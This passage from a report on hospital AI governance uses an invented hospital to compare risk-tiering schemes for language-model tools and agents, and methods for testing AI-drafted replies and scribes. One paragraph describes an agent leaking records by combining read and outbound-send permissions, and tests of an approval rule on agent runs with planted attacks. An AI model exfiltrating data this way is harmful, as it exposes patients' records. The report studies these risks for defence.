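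| Does it handle recordings of people, facial recognition, fingerprints, genetic data, claims data or other sensitive data? | No: the vendor filters out genetic and insurance data |
| Will users find it hard to understand how it reached its output? | Yes |
| Does monitoring it take advanced expertise? | Yes: to find omissions, a clinician must compare drafts with records |
| Does the reviewer have any other significant concern? | No |

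Five answers are "yes", so the tool goes to in-depth review. A "yes" on trust, vulnerable settings or other concerns would also have marked it as high risk immediately. Without the director's exclusions, the tool would be high risk no matter how well it performed.

During the in-depth review, the data scientist and the business owner describe the worst that could happen, calling in other experts when needed. They decide whether the harm would be minor and, if not, whether the workflow around the tool controls it well enough. They also answer questions about device regulation, benefits, fairness, billing and hiring, privacy, the evidence behind the tool and human oversight. For several of these questions, an answer of "uncertain" counts as high risk. If they find a mistaken screening answer during the discussion, they can correct it and return the tool to the low tier.

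The three ratings have these definitions:

- **Low:** any adverse effects should be minor and apparent to the user and the business owner, and the screen found no ethical, equity, compliance or regulatory concern.
- **Moderate:** adverse effects are more than minor but workflows adequately address them, or the reviewers found or suspected ethical, equity, compliance or regulatory issues that the hospital has appropriately mitigated.
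- **High:** adverse effects could be significant, or such issues remain without an adequate remedy, or there is too little evidence to recommend going ahead.

One high-risk answer in the in-depth review makes the whole tool high risk. Advocate sends every high-risk tool to its AI governance committee, which can let it proceed, ask for a pilot or study, or refuse it.

A high rating can therefore mean that a tool is dangerous or only that nobody has shown it to be safe, and the committee needs to know which. The business owner's role is also a weak point in the procedure. At Larkmere, the director who wants the tool would help decide whether the committee discusses it, with a data scientist as the main check. The committee could guard against this by reading a few moderate ratings each quarter.

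### Checked drafts and automatic replies

Suppose the director later asks to send the replies automatically, to save clinicians the checking time. The model and the messages stay the same. Assume that another hospital has good error figures for checked drafts, that Larkmere's own test went well, and that the drafts work equally well for the main patient groups. These in-depth answers change:

| In-depth question | A clinician checks each draft | Replies go out automatically |
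|---|---|---|
| Could the software meet the FDA's definition of a device? | No: the doctor can see and review the record entries behind each draft | Yes or uncertain: high risk |
| Could adverse effects be significant? | No: figures from the other hospital show that clinicians catch dangerous drafts | Yes: high risk |
| If harms are more than minor, do workflows control them? | Yes | No: high risk |
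| Does substantial evidence show that benefits outweigh risks? | Yes | No, because the evidence comes from hospitals that check drafts: high risk |
| Is the reporting on the tool's development sound, with no "blackbox" model that could do more than minor harm? | Yes | No: high risk |
| Does the tool automate patient communication without human review, in a way that could harm health? | No | Yes: high risk |

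The checked version is moderate risk and can go ahead without a committee discussion. The automatic version is high risk on six counts, any one of which would be enough to make it so. The privacy question could add a seventh if Larkmere had an ethical duty to tell patients about the AI and failed to. If the director limited automatic replies to questions about parking, most of these answers would probably change back, because a wrong reply could hardly harm anyone's health.

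The moderate rating for checked drafts is less secure than it looks in the table. It depends first on whether reviewers take the clinician's check into account when they judge how much harm a draft could do. Wells and colleagues want every tool judged together with its workflow, which suggests that reviewers should. But their instruction on "blackbox" tools does not mention mitigation, and they define these tools to include any deep learning model too complex to understand, which covers every large language model. A reviewer who left out the check would rate Larkmere's checked drafts as high risk, along with almost every other language model used in care.

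The second difficulty is a question on outside evidence, under which a tool is high risk unless that evidence is strong enough to make local validation unnecessary, or the local setting closely resembles the one in which the developer built and tested the tool. Larkmere could not have claimed either when it filed the request, because its letters take days to reach the medication list. The published question does not specify how the rating changes after a hospital's own test. The sensible reading is that a good result removes the high-risk rating, but the checked drafts would still have been high risk at first.

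### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe records the patient and the doctor, so the answer to the screening question on sensitive data is "yes". In the screening table, that answer only sends the tool to in-depth review, but the in-depth table lists it among the screening answers that already make a tool high risk. Read literally, the in-depth table makes a scribe high risk just for recording people, even if every patient agrees and the doctor corrects and signs every note.

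This may be a drafting inconsistency, because the in-depth review has a separate question about recording people without their knowledge, which would be redundant if every recording were already high risk. A hospital that copies the tables would still be adopting the rule that every recording is high risk.

A scribe used throughout a hospital would probably reach the high tier anyway, because it will eventually record a conversation about hospice care or consent to surgery, which triggers the question on vulnerable settings. Larkmere could avoid this by telling doctors to switch the scribe off for such conversations, but that relies on them remembering.

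The strict reading would noticeably increase the committee's work. Suppose Larkmere receives 60 requests a year and half pass the screen, as at Advocate. If most of the other 30 record people or run on a language model, nearly all of them go to the committee, at two or three a month. Many health systems in Elion's report complete that many decisions in total. Discussing the fifth scribe in the same detail as the first would take time that the committee needs for an unsupervised chatbot.

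Larkmere could instead treat recording as a reason for in-depth review and reserve the high rating for secret recording. A scribe with patient consent and signed notes could then be rated moderate, provided that reviewers count only the harm that remains after the doctor's check. The change would be reasonable, but the committee should make it openly and in writing. Otherwise, each reviewer will decide alone which of the published tables to follow.

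### A numerical score

Kumar, Sporn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, propose calculating the tier. Their Comprehensive Algorithmic Oversight and Stewardship framework rates each tool from 0 to 1 on three variables:

- *Clinical impact (CI)* is the tool's direct effect on decisions about patient care. Scheduling software is near the bottom and decision support in intensive care near the top.
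- *Data sensitivity (DS)* reflects the type and volume of protected health information. Reviewers judge it with a modified version of the Caldicott Principles, the British rules for handling patient information.
- *Operational dependency (OD)* is how far critical hospital infrastructure relies on the tool, from a standalone program to one integrated across a hospital network.

The risk score is the square root of the sum of the squares:

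R = √(CI² + DS² + OD²)

| Tier | Score | Example from Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, minimal | Below 0.2 | Automated appointment reminders |
| 1, low | 0.2 to below 0.4 | Language processing for medical transcription |
| 2, moderate | 0.4 to below 0.6 | AI-assisted radiology screening |
| 3, high | 0.6 to below 0.8 | Predicting deterioration in intensive care |
| 4, critical | 0.8 and above | Robotic surgical assistants |

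Suppose Larkmere rates its checked drafts at 0.5 for clinical impact, 0.7 for data sensitivity and 0.3 for operational dependency. The squares of these ratings add up to 0.83 (0.25 + 0.49 + 0.09), and the square root of that is about 0.91, which puts a tool for drafting messages in the same tier as a surgical robot.

The cut-offs seem to be the cause. Kumar and colleagues call the formula normalised, but its maximum is √3 (about 1.73), not 1. A rating of 0.8 on any one variable therefore puts a request in the top tier, as do three middling ratings of 0.47. The formula also puts Larkmere's two versions in the same tier. If automatic sending raises clinical impact to 0.8, the score becomes 1.10, which is still Tier 4. Dividing both scores by √3 would give 0.53 for checked drafts (Tier 2) and 0.64 for automatic replies (Tier 3), which is more plausible and close to FAIR-AI's result.

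The mistake would be serious because the framework calls for retraining Tier 3 and Tier 4 systems every six months to keep them fair, and Larkmere can't retrain the model it rents.

A scribe would be low risk by Kumar and colleagues' example but high risk by FAIR-AI's in-depth table. Kumar and colleagues put medical transcription in Tier 1, which requires data sensitivity below 0.4. It is hard to see how a recording of a whole consultation could score so low.

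### The case for and against scores

Wells and colleagues considered but rejected a composite score for FAIR-AI. They argue that the data for a reliable calculation rarely exist and that adding up weighted ratings can dilute a single serious risk. A total can also hide the effect of the workflow, such as a human check before any action.

A score for AI in virtual reality psychotherapy is a clear example of the dilution. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR* rates seven factors from 0 to 3 and adds them up. A total of 14 or more brings the closest oversight, and 7 or less the lightest. A single-site pilot for suicidal patients, in which the AI decides by itself when to confront them with a feared situation, would score 3 for clinical risk, 3 for autonomy and 1 for being a pilot. The other four factors would score 0 if the pilot had fewer than 25 users a month, collected almost no data, and had trained staff and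 a good budget. The total would be 7, so this very dangerous use would get the lightest oversight.

The formula from Kumar and colleagues avoids this problem because one high rating is enough to put a tool in the top tier. But so many tools reach that tier that placement there gives little information about any of them.

The best argument for scores is consistency. The same ratings always produce the same tier, no matter who wants the tool or how persuasive they are. The ratings also leave a record, so a later reviewer can see which factor decided the result, such as data sensitivity. But reviewers have to agree on the ratings first. If one gives a tool 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and another gives it 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the scores are 0.54 and 0.71, which are a tier apart. Written descriptions of each step help. For example, the psychotherapy score defines its scale by user numbers, and reviewers are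 unlikely to disagree about whether a tool has 500 users. Kumar and colleagues mostly describe only the ends of their scales.

FAIR-AI's questions have a similar problem, as the "blackbox" question shows. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals may need to reword questions so that different reviewers give the same rating, and they leave studying these discrepancies to future work. Larkmere could check whether its own reviewers agree in an afternoon, by having two people separately rate the same twenty old requests and compare their answers.

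A hospital can also use a score for only part of the decision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) uses pass-or-fail "floors" so that a good average cannot hide a critical failure. Larkmere could use a score to order its queue and still send the committee any tool that writes to patients unsupervised, whatever its score.

### Tiers for agents

Many hospitals already sort software by how sensitive its data is. This works well enough when the main danger is that the wrong person reads something, but it can underrate the risk from software that takes actions. Suppose Larkmere has a read-only tool that summarises psychiatric notes for the treating doctor, and an agent that reschedules appointments and sees only names, times and clinic codes. By data sensitivity, the summary tool is riskier. But the agent could misread a holiday calendar and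 cancel 400 appointments overnight, some of them for chemotherapy, and patients would have the messages before staff noticed.

Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that hospital access controls determine who may see which data, but that an agent's risk depends on the damage its actions can do. He would assess whether anyone can reverse an action, whether it touches a live system of record, and how far its effects spread before a human sees it. His article is an opinion piece by an AI product leader and has no incident data, but the distinction holds for the rescheduling agent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses much the same factors for banks and adds autonomy, measured by the number of steps an agent takes between human checks. Under these criteria, two agents built on the same model can belong in different tiers.

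FAIR-AI covers some of this. Its question on human oversight applies to automated actions that could harm patients' health, and another question applies to billing output that leaves the hospital or enters a patient's permanent record without human intervention. Neither would apply to an agent that gave 300 employees the wrong access rights, so reviewers would have to identify that risk through the general questions about harm.

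Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes by whether someone can undo them. The Larkmere examples are invented.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule | Example at Larkmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Act alone | Looks up a clinic's opening hours |
| Restorable | The agent can put back a saved earlier state, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify | Moves an unread message to another folder |
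| Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand | Holds an appointment slot that it can release |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access rights | Ask every time | Lets a new group of staff open a set of records |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the action | Never act alone | Sends a reply to a patient |

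Deleting a message doesn't undo sending it once someone outside has received it, because that person may have read it and acted on it. Under this scheme, Larkmere's automatic replies belong in the strictest class, while a draft that waits for a doctor hasn't been sent to anyone yet.

A change made inside the hospital can be hard to undo. If an agent wrongly edits a medication list on Monday and a nurse adds an allergy on Tuesday, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit would remove both the mistake and the allergy. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring a complete saved copy erased a colleague's later edits every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved if they were on the same line. An undo function is therefore a poor reason to put an agent in a low tier unless someone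 has tested it under realistic conditions.

Waghmare and Sufi themselves point out that reversibility can't replace severity. A reply about parking and a reply about a blood thinner are equally irreversible, but only the second can kill someone. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts agents by how severe and direct the harm would be, from administrative errors to immediate harm through time-critical actions. Larkmere needs to consider both reversibility and severity. It could allow automatic replies about parking even though they are irreversible, and require approval for some reversible actions because of the damage they could do before anyone reversed them. Data sensitivity also matters because access to sensitive data can considerably raise the risk of an agent that only reads, as Hsu and colleagues note.

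These ratings apply to individual actions rather than to whole agents. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, assign one of five levels of autonomy to each pairing of a task with an action. Larkmere's checked drafts would be "human-confirmed execution", and its automatic replies would be "bounded delegated action", the next level up. The two levels differ in whether a person authorises each case, and the same difference moved the reply tool from moderate to high risk under FAIR-AI. Liu and Liu say independent studies still need to assess whether different people would assign the same levels.

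When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings for the undo scheme, only 75 matched his. This suggests that even a clear definition leaves much to judgement, though it is not a proper measure of agreement, because Sufi was a co-author and mostly approved suggestions from an AI. One source of disagreement was who would have to carry out the recovery.

Rating each action separately can also miss dangerous combinations. An agent allowed to read records and send messages to outside addresses could leak the records, although neither permission alone would allow this. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that raises the risk class of any action that could send data out once the agent has read some. They applied it to recorded runs of an AI agent, some of which contained planted attacks. The rule would have required approval for all 29 harmful actions they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule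 that separated reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. The whole improvement depended on treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, and replaying old runs can't show how people would have answered the approval requests.

Every tier that relies on approval depends on somebody considering the request. Before accepting that a person is in control, Hsu and colleagues would check the approval log for how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject. If the log shows reflexive approval, they classify the agent as more autonomous, whatever its settings. By that standard, if Larkmere's doctors send most drafts within three seconds of opening them, the reply tool belongs in the high tier with the automatic version.

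## Testing a language model before approval

Larkmere's reply-drafting tool got a moderate rating on the assumption that clinicians catch dangerous drafts. Before approving it, the committee needs evidence that they do, and it needs to know how often the tool writes such drafts. The developer and the vendor can supply some of this evidence, but the most useful evidence has to come from Larkmere's own messages and doctors.

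### What committees ask for

Valley Health System in New Jersey makes vendors fill in a detailed questionnaire on model design, bias, retraining and hallucinations, and an internal task force then writes a risk assessment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*. WakeMed in North Carolina starts with small pilots among "engaged clinicians". Nine kinds of evidence are in common use across institutions.

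| Evidence | What it can show Larkmere | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system card | How the underlying model did in the developer's tests before release | How the model behaves with the vendor's instructions and Larkmere's records |
| Vendor's model card and questionnaire | Intended use, known limits, the model behind the product, the vendor's own test results | Whether the vendor chose easy tests |
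| Published studies | Error rates and effects at other hospitals | Whether the version, language and workflow match Larkmere's |
| Security and privacy review | Where patient data goes, who can read it and how long the vendor keeps it | Whether the drafts are correct |
| Local validation | Errors in drafts for Larkmere's past messages | What doctors do with a wrong draft |
| Silent run | Errors on live messages, with the records as incomplete as they really are that day | What doctors do with a wrong draft |
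| Limited pilot | How doctors use and edit drafts, and how long it takes them | Rare errors, and the habits of less keen colleagues |
| Results by patient group | Whether errors fall more heavily on some patients | Differences in groups too small to measure |
| Cost and benefit | Whether the time saved exceeds the time spent checking | Whether the tool is safe |

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It usually covers the model's dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse and tendency to make things up, and sometimes includes scores on medical questions. A hospital can use it mainly to plan tests. If the developer reports that the model often fails to mention missing information, Larkmere should try the tool on patients whose records have gaps. The committee should also check that the card covers the version in the product, because a vendor may use an older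 or smaller model than the developer's latest.

The vendor's model card describes the finished product, so it is closer to what Larkmere would use. A questionnaire works best when it asks for numbers, because almost any vendor will answer yes to "Do you test for hallucinations?" Larkmere could ask how many drafts the vendor tested, who marked them, what counted as a serious error and how many the markers found. It may need a contract term to get these answers.

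Published studies often do not measure safety. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes the limited launch of Scout, a record-search tool built at Duke. It covers adoption, repeat use and computing demand, but does not assess the tool's performance or clinical outcomes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports an average quality score of 37.06 out of 40 for an AI scribe's notes and 34.6 for clinicians' own, but it compared only 18 pairs of notes. If a scribe made a serious error in one note in ten, a sample of 18 notes would still contain no serious errors about 15 percent of the time. In the editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro accept that scribes probably save time and call for systematic measurement of harm.

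### Why accuracy measures do not carry over to text

A hospital can test a readmission score by counting how many of its predictions were right. A language model's draft reply to a patient is harder to assess because it may contain several statements, any of which could be wrong, and may omit something the patient needed to know. The errors also vary in seriousness, from a misspelt clinic name to a doubled dose.

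An error rate depends on whether reviewers count by sentence or by note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 sentences that found a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent. If hallucinations occurred independently across sentences, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one. The same review could therefore support a vendor's claim that more than 98 percent of sentences are free of hallucinations and a critic's claim that about a quarter of such notes contain one.

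Researchers can also use automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference written by a person. "Keep taking the tablet" and "Stop taking the tablet" share three of their four words but give opposite instructions. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, reject such measures because they miss clinical meaning.

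The reference note may also be wrong, so a scribe scored against it could lose marks for being more accurate than the doctor. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. By their strict standard, every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

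### Counting errors by kind and severity

An error taxonomy, a fixed list of the ways a text can go wrong, can replace an accuracy score. Chen and colleagues built one for drafted replies at Stanford. Physicians and researchers wrote a first list. A language model then applied it to 1,000 messages and proposed additions, and a physician reorganised the result into 59 error codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication, accessibility, bias, and privacy.

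A physician then applied the codes to 100 drafts and found errors in 57, nearly all of them in clinical reasoning. That figure overstates the usual rate because the researchers included extra drafts that an automatic checker had flagged. It also counts minor faults as well as serious ones, since one of the codes is for drafts that are too short.

Committees mostly need to know about serious errors. UC Davis Health worked with its AI oversight committee on a short survey that asks how serious the errors in an AI scribe's notes are. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot in July and August 2024, in which 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that the scribe drafted.

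| Type of error | Share of the 356 drafts with it | Share with a serious one (4 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 18% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information from the visit, wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen drafts (5.3 percent) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 would have had such an error. The survey took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, so other hospitals could easily copy it. However, the physicians were volunteers who rated drafts from their own visits, and they could report only the errors they noticed.

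*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and had a language model search the 565 resulting notes for errors. It then instructed the same model and one from another company to reject every finding they could defensibly reject, and a third model decided the cases on which they disagreed. At least one error remained in 31.3 percent of the notes. One scribe replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. The scribes had no access to patient records, which partly explains why they invented names and dates. When invented names and dates were excluded, the rate was 24.8 percent.

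Fox and colleagues also measured how much their instructions affected the result. They had the same model review the suspected errors in a fifth of the notes twice, once with the strict instruction and once with a lenient one. The model confirmed 9.3 percent of the suspected errors with the strict instruction and 79 percent with the lenient one. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 28 to 97 percent.

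Error rates from two vendors are not comparable unless both gave their reviewers the same instructions. Before its own test, Larkmere should write down what counts as a serious error, with examples, and give this to every reviewer. It should also have them mark some replies that doctors wrote without AI, because those contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31 percent of its AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits.

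### Rubrics written by clinicians

A rubric is a marking scheme for a single case. A clinician reads the case, lists what a good text must contain and gives each item a weight. A grader then judges how far the text meets each item, from 0 to 1, and the score is the weighted average:

S = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is an item's weight and s is how far the text meets it. Once the rubric exists, a hospital can score any number of drafts or product versions against it without asking the clinician again.

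A rubric score can also hide a dangerous error. Suppose a Larkmere rubric has 25 points, 5 of them for telling the patient that the cardiologist stopped the tablet. A draft that leaves this out but earns every other point scores 80 percent. Larkmere would do better to make such items pass-or-fail and report those failures separately.

#### The Hyperscribe study

The largest published use of rubrics on a product in clinical use is an evaluation of Hyperscribe, a scribe that turns the audio of a consultation into structured entries in the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of it on 823 cases. Of these, 736 came from real visits by 168 patients, and the team generated the other 87 to cover situations missing from the real cases. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded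 the work, and its employees or contractors designed the study and analysed the results.

Twenty clinicians wrote the rubrics. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. A language model then used the rubric to score each of those two notes three times. The team accepted a rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was higher than the highest score for the worst. The team used 1,646 rubrics in all, two for each case, written by different clinicians.

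Each version generated ten notes per case, five with OpenAI models and five with Anthropic models. The median score was between 83 and 84 percent for the first four versions and about 95 percent for the last three. The rise coincided with a switch to newer underlying models. Earlier changes to the prompts and the data structure had barely changed the median, so a vendor's choice of model may matter more than its own engineering.

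| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the 823 cases | About $320 |
| Writing rubrics by hand | 919 clinician hours, including training |
| Writing 823 further rubrics with a language model | About $14 |
| Generating and scoring about 57,000 notes | About $25,000, or $3,600 per version |

Shah and colleagues' total of $25,334 leaves out the clinicians' time. They put the cost of a clinician's rubric at $29.50 for just under 18 minutes' work, or about $100 an hour. At that rate, the clinicians' 919 hours would add roughly $92,000.

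A model-written rubric cost about two cents. In the companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), Shah and colleagues compare how similarly the rubrics ranked the same notes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the later versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other at 0.38 to 0.43 and with the model's at 0.42 to 0.46. Agreement was only moderate partly because most of these notes scored near the top, which left little to rank. The result supports using cheap rubrics to cover more cases, but the clinicians' moderate agreement with each other is a weak standard for the model to match.

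The study also collected 107 comments from users over about three months in 2025. Error reports fell from 79 to 30 percent of the comments, and praise rose from 14 to 45 percent. Commenting was voluntary, so these shares would also change if frustrated users stopped writing, even if the error rate stayed the same.

A committee considering Hyperscribe would still have much to test. The rubrics measured how faithfully a note recorded the visit, not whether the clinical decisions were sound. The median score of 95 percent doesn't show how many notes contained a dangerous error, and a quarter of the notes scored about 80 percent or less. Only about half of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians drafted passed the acceptance test, which favours differences that the scoring model can detect. The vendor also improved its product over seven rounds on the same 823 cases, so the product may do worse on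 new ones.

Some failures appear only in live use. Shah and colleagues list "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause among the problems that needed longer investigation. Testing the scribe on old cases one at a time might never have revealed it. A hospital would need to run the scribe in its own clinics and check whether patients' data were being mixed.

### Grading by another model

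A second language model can check thousands of drafts overnight. Chen and colleagues had one check Stanford's drafted replies for errors using their 59 codes. Given the message, the draft and basic record data, it assigned exactly the same set of codes as the physician in 33 of 100 cases. This rose to 50 when it also had up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' answers, but it still found only 59 of the 102 errors the physician had coded and flagged 75 that the physician had not.

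Graders are particularly poor at noticing what is missing. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed in a single fact and tested eight grader designs on them. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the graders scored it below the correct one 79 to 94 percent of the time. When the flawed note lacked a fact, they did so 50 to 63 percent of the time, and guessing would have achieved 50 percent. Rewording the question or taking a vote among several answers didn't help much.

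The grader did better at detecting omissions when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of them. One version of this method caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Another caught 24.6 percent and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent.

Larkmere could adapt the method by having the grader list each patient's current medicines, recent changes and allergies before it reads the draft. This would catch a draft that didn't reflect a change in the record, but it would miss the stopped tablet if nobody had scanned the cardiologist's letter yet.

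Larkmere should also test the grader. It could have two clinicians mark 200 drafts, including some from which they had deliberately removed a fact, and see how many the grader gets right. It should repeat this whenever the grader's model or instructions change. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends periodic checks like this, and silent runs for graders that will work on live cases. Results can also depend on which model is used as the grader. Fox and colleagues found that, under the same strict instruction, one company's model flagged 27.8 percent of notes and another's flagged 54.8 percent.

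### How many drafts to read

Suppose Larkmere's tool would write 100,000 drafts a year after the director's exclusions. Reviewers read 300 of them chosen at random and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero, because 300 clean drafts might be luck.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no error in n drafts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule of thumb used earlier for 500 test messages.

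| Drafts read, with no serious error found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Serious errors this allows in 100,000 drafts | Hours at 18 minutes each | Hours at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 3,000 | 30 | 5 |
| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 | 90 | 15 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 | 900 | 150 |

The 18-minute figure comes from Hyperscribe's clinicians, who were writing rubrics as well as reading. Checking a short reply against the record should take less time, though three minutes is probably too little for a patient with a long history. At 18 minutes each, 3,000 drafts would take one doctor about half a working year.

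If reviewers find one serious error in 3,000 drafts, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent, or 160 serious errors a year. The figures in the table hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice one in three of them, the true rate could be 3 percent even when they find none in 300 drafts.

Larkmere can save many hours by having reviewers read the drafts most likely to do harm. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 drafts concern medicines and the rest can't seriously hurt anyone. If reviewers read 300 medicine drafts and find no serious error, the bound for that group is 1 percent, or 100 a year. To get the same limit from random drafts, they would have to read 3,000 without finding a serious error. The saving depends on the assumption about the other 90,000, so reviewers should read a sample of those too.

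An automatic grader can help to choose which drafts clinicians read, but it can't show that the rest are acceptable. If it flags 37 percent of the drafts with omissions, it passes the other 63 percent. Clinicians therefore need to read a random sample of the passed drafts as well as the flagged ones.

### Silent runs, pilots and patient groups

Past messages are convenient for a first test, but they can make the tool look better than it is. When reviewers replay a message from March, the record may include a letter that had not been scanned when the patient wrote. A silent run avoids this because the tool drafts from the record as it stands at the time. At 100,000 drafts a year, Larkmere would collect 3,000 in under two weeks, so the reviewers' time limits how many drafts they can test. A silent run also provides the doctor's own reply, written without seeing the draft, for comparison.

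A limited pilot comes next, since only a pilot shows how doctors handle the model's drafts in practice. Volunteers tend to be keener than their colleagues and may check the drafts more carefully at first. In the UC Davis pilot, individual physicians changed between 1.9 and 69.3 percent of the words on average, so the result from a pilot of six enthusiasts could fall anywhere in that range.

Committees need to plan ahead to get useful results by patient group, because a large sample can still include very few people from a given group. Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of 66 documents, that health data often include too few people from some groups. If 4 percent of Larkmere's messages are in Spanish, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 120 of them. If no serious errors were found in those 120, the upper bound on the serious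 error rate would be 2.5 percent for Spanish speakers, 25 times the bound for all patients. Larkmere should deliberately include more Spanish messages in its sample.

An ordinary test would miss some errors that affect particular groups. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One AI scribe carried 11 of them into the note and another carried 12. In 10 cases the interpreter misreported what the patient had said, and one scribe repeated 8 of these mistakes while the other repeated all 10. A reviewer who compared the note with the interpreter's English would have marked these passages as accurate, so only someone who understood the patient's language could have found the errors.

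Tests in English may also reveal little about how a model will perform in a clinic that works in another language. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic whose AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a note that the patient reported no fun. A Dutch doctor would catch these errors, but a scribe that makes them may also swap one real drug for another, which would be harder to notice.

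### Stanford's fair, useful and reliable models

Stanford Health Care gathers much of this evidence in a single assessment called FURM (fair, useful and reliable models), which data scientists at its medical school developed. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* describes its three stages. Reviewers ask what the tool is for and why the hospital needs it, then how it will fit into the workflow, and finally what its impact will be. The workflow stage includes model training and testing. Reviewers also ask whether anyone has tested the model's safety in a similar setting.

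For Larkmere, the first stage might show that half the messages are appointment requests, which a better booking page would handle without AI. The workflow stage would reveal the unscanned letters.

The same paper criticises FURM for having no standard performance test that a tool must pass. Reviewers make a well-informed decision, but two groups could decide differently on the same error rate. A hospital that adopts FURM should therefore set its own limit for serious errors before it sees the results.

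Stanford also decides in advance what kind of value it expects from a model. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), the chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, separates hard from soft value. Hard value includes revenue, savings, shorter stays and fewer readmissions. Stanford uses AI scribes for their soft value, because they let doctors give patients better attention. It doesn't expect doctors to see more patients.

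Evidence on AI-drafted replies to patients shows why a hospital should estimate a tool's benefit before buying it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a large New York health system used 19.4 percent of the drafts. The tool also wrote drafts for the 80 percent of messages that got no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covered 35 studies of such tools, found that live pilots had low use and inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

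Suppose Larkmere's doctors use 20,000 of the 100,000 drafts each year and save a minute on each, or 333 hours in total. If they spend ten seconds reading each of the other 80,000, they lose 222 hours. The net saving is 111 hours a year, so the tool would take about eight years to make up for a 900-hour test. These figures are invented, but a real tool with a small benefit may not justify the testing it needs either. Larkmere could share the test with other hospitals that use the same product, or restrict the tool to messages where a mistake does little harm.

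General chat assistants need a different approach, because nobody can list their uses beforehand. After ChatGPT came out, Stanford gave its whole workforce a secure chat service and watched how people used it. It then built ChatEHR, which lets staff ask questions about a patient's record, and automated tasks that people kept repeating. A committee can test an automation much like any other tool, because its task is fixed. The conversations that precede an automation are harder to test, and the hospital has to accept some untested use to learn from them.

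### Whether human checking can stand in for testing

Vendors and hospitals often answer concerns about errors by pointing out that a clinician reviews everything. *Regulating the drafting fiction* finds that official guidance on scribes also treats the clinician's verification as the central safeguard, but that the documents differ on what verification means and which errors it should detect.

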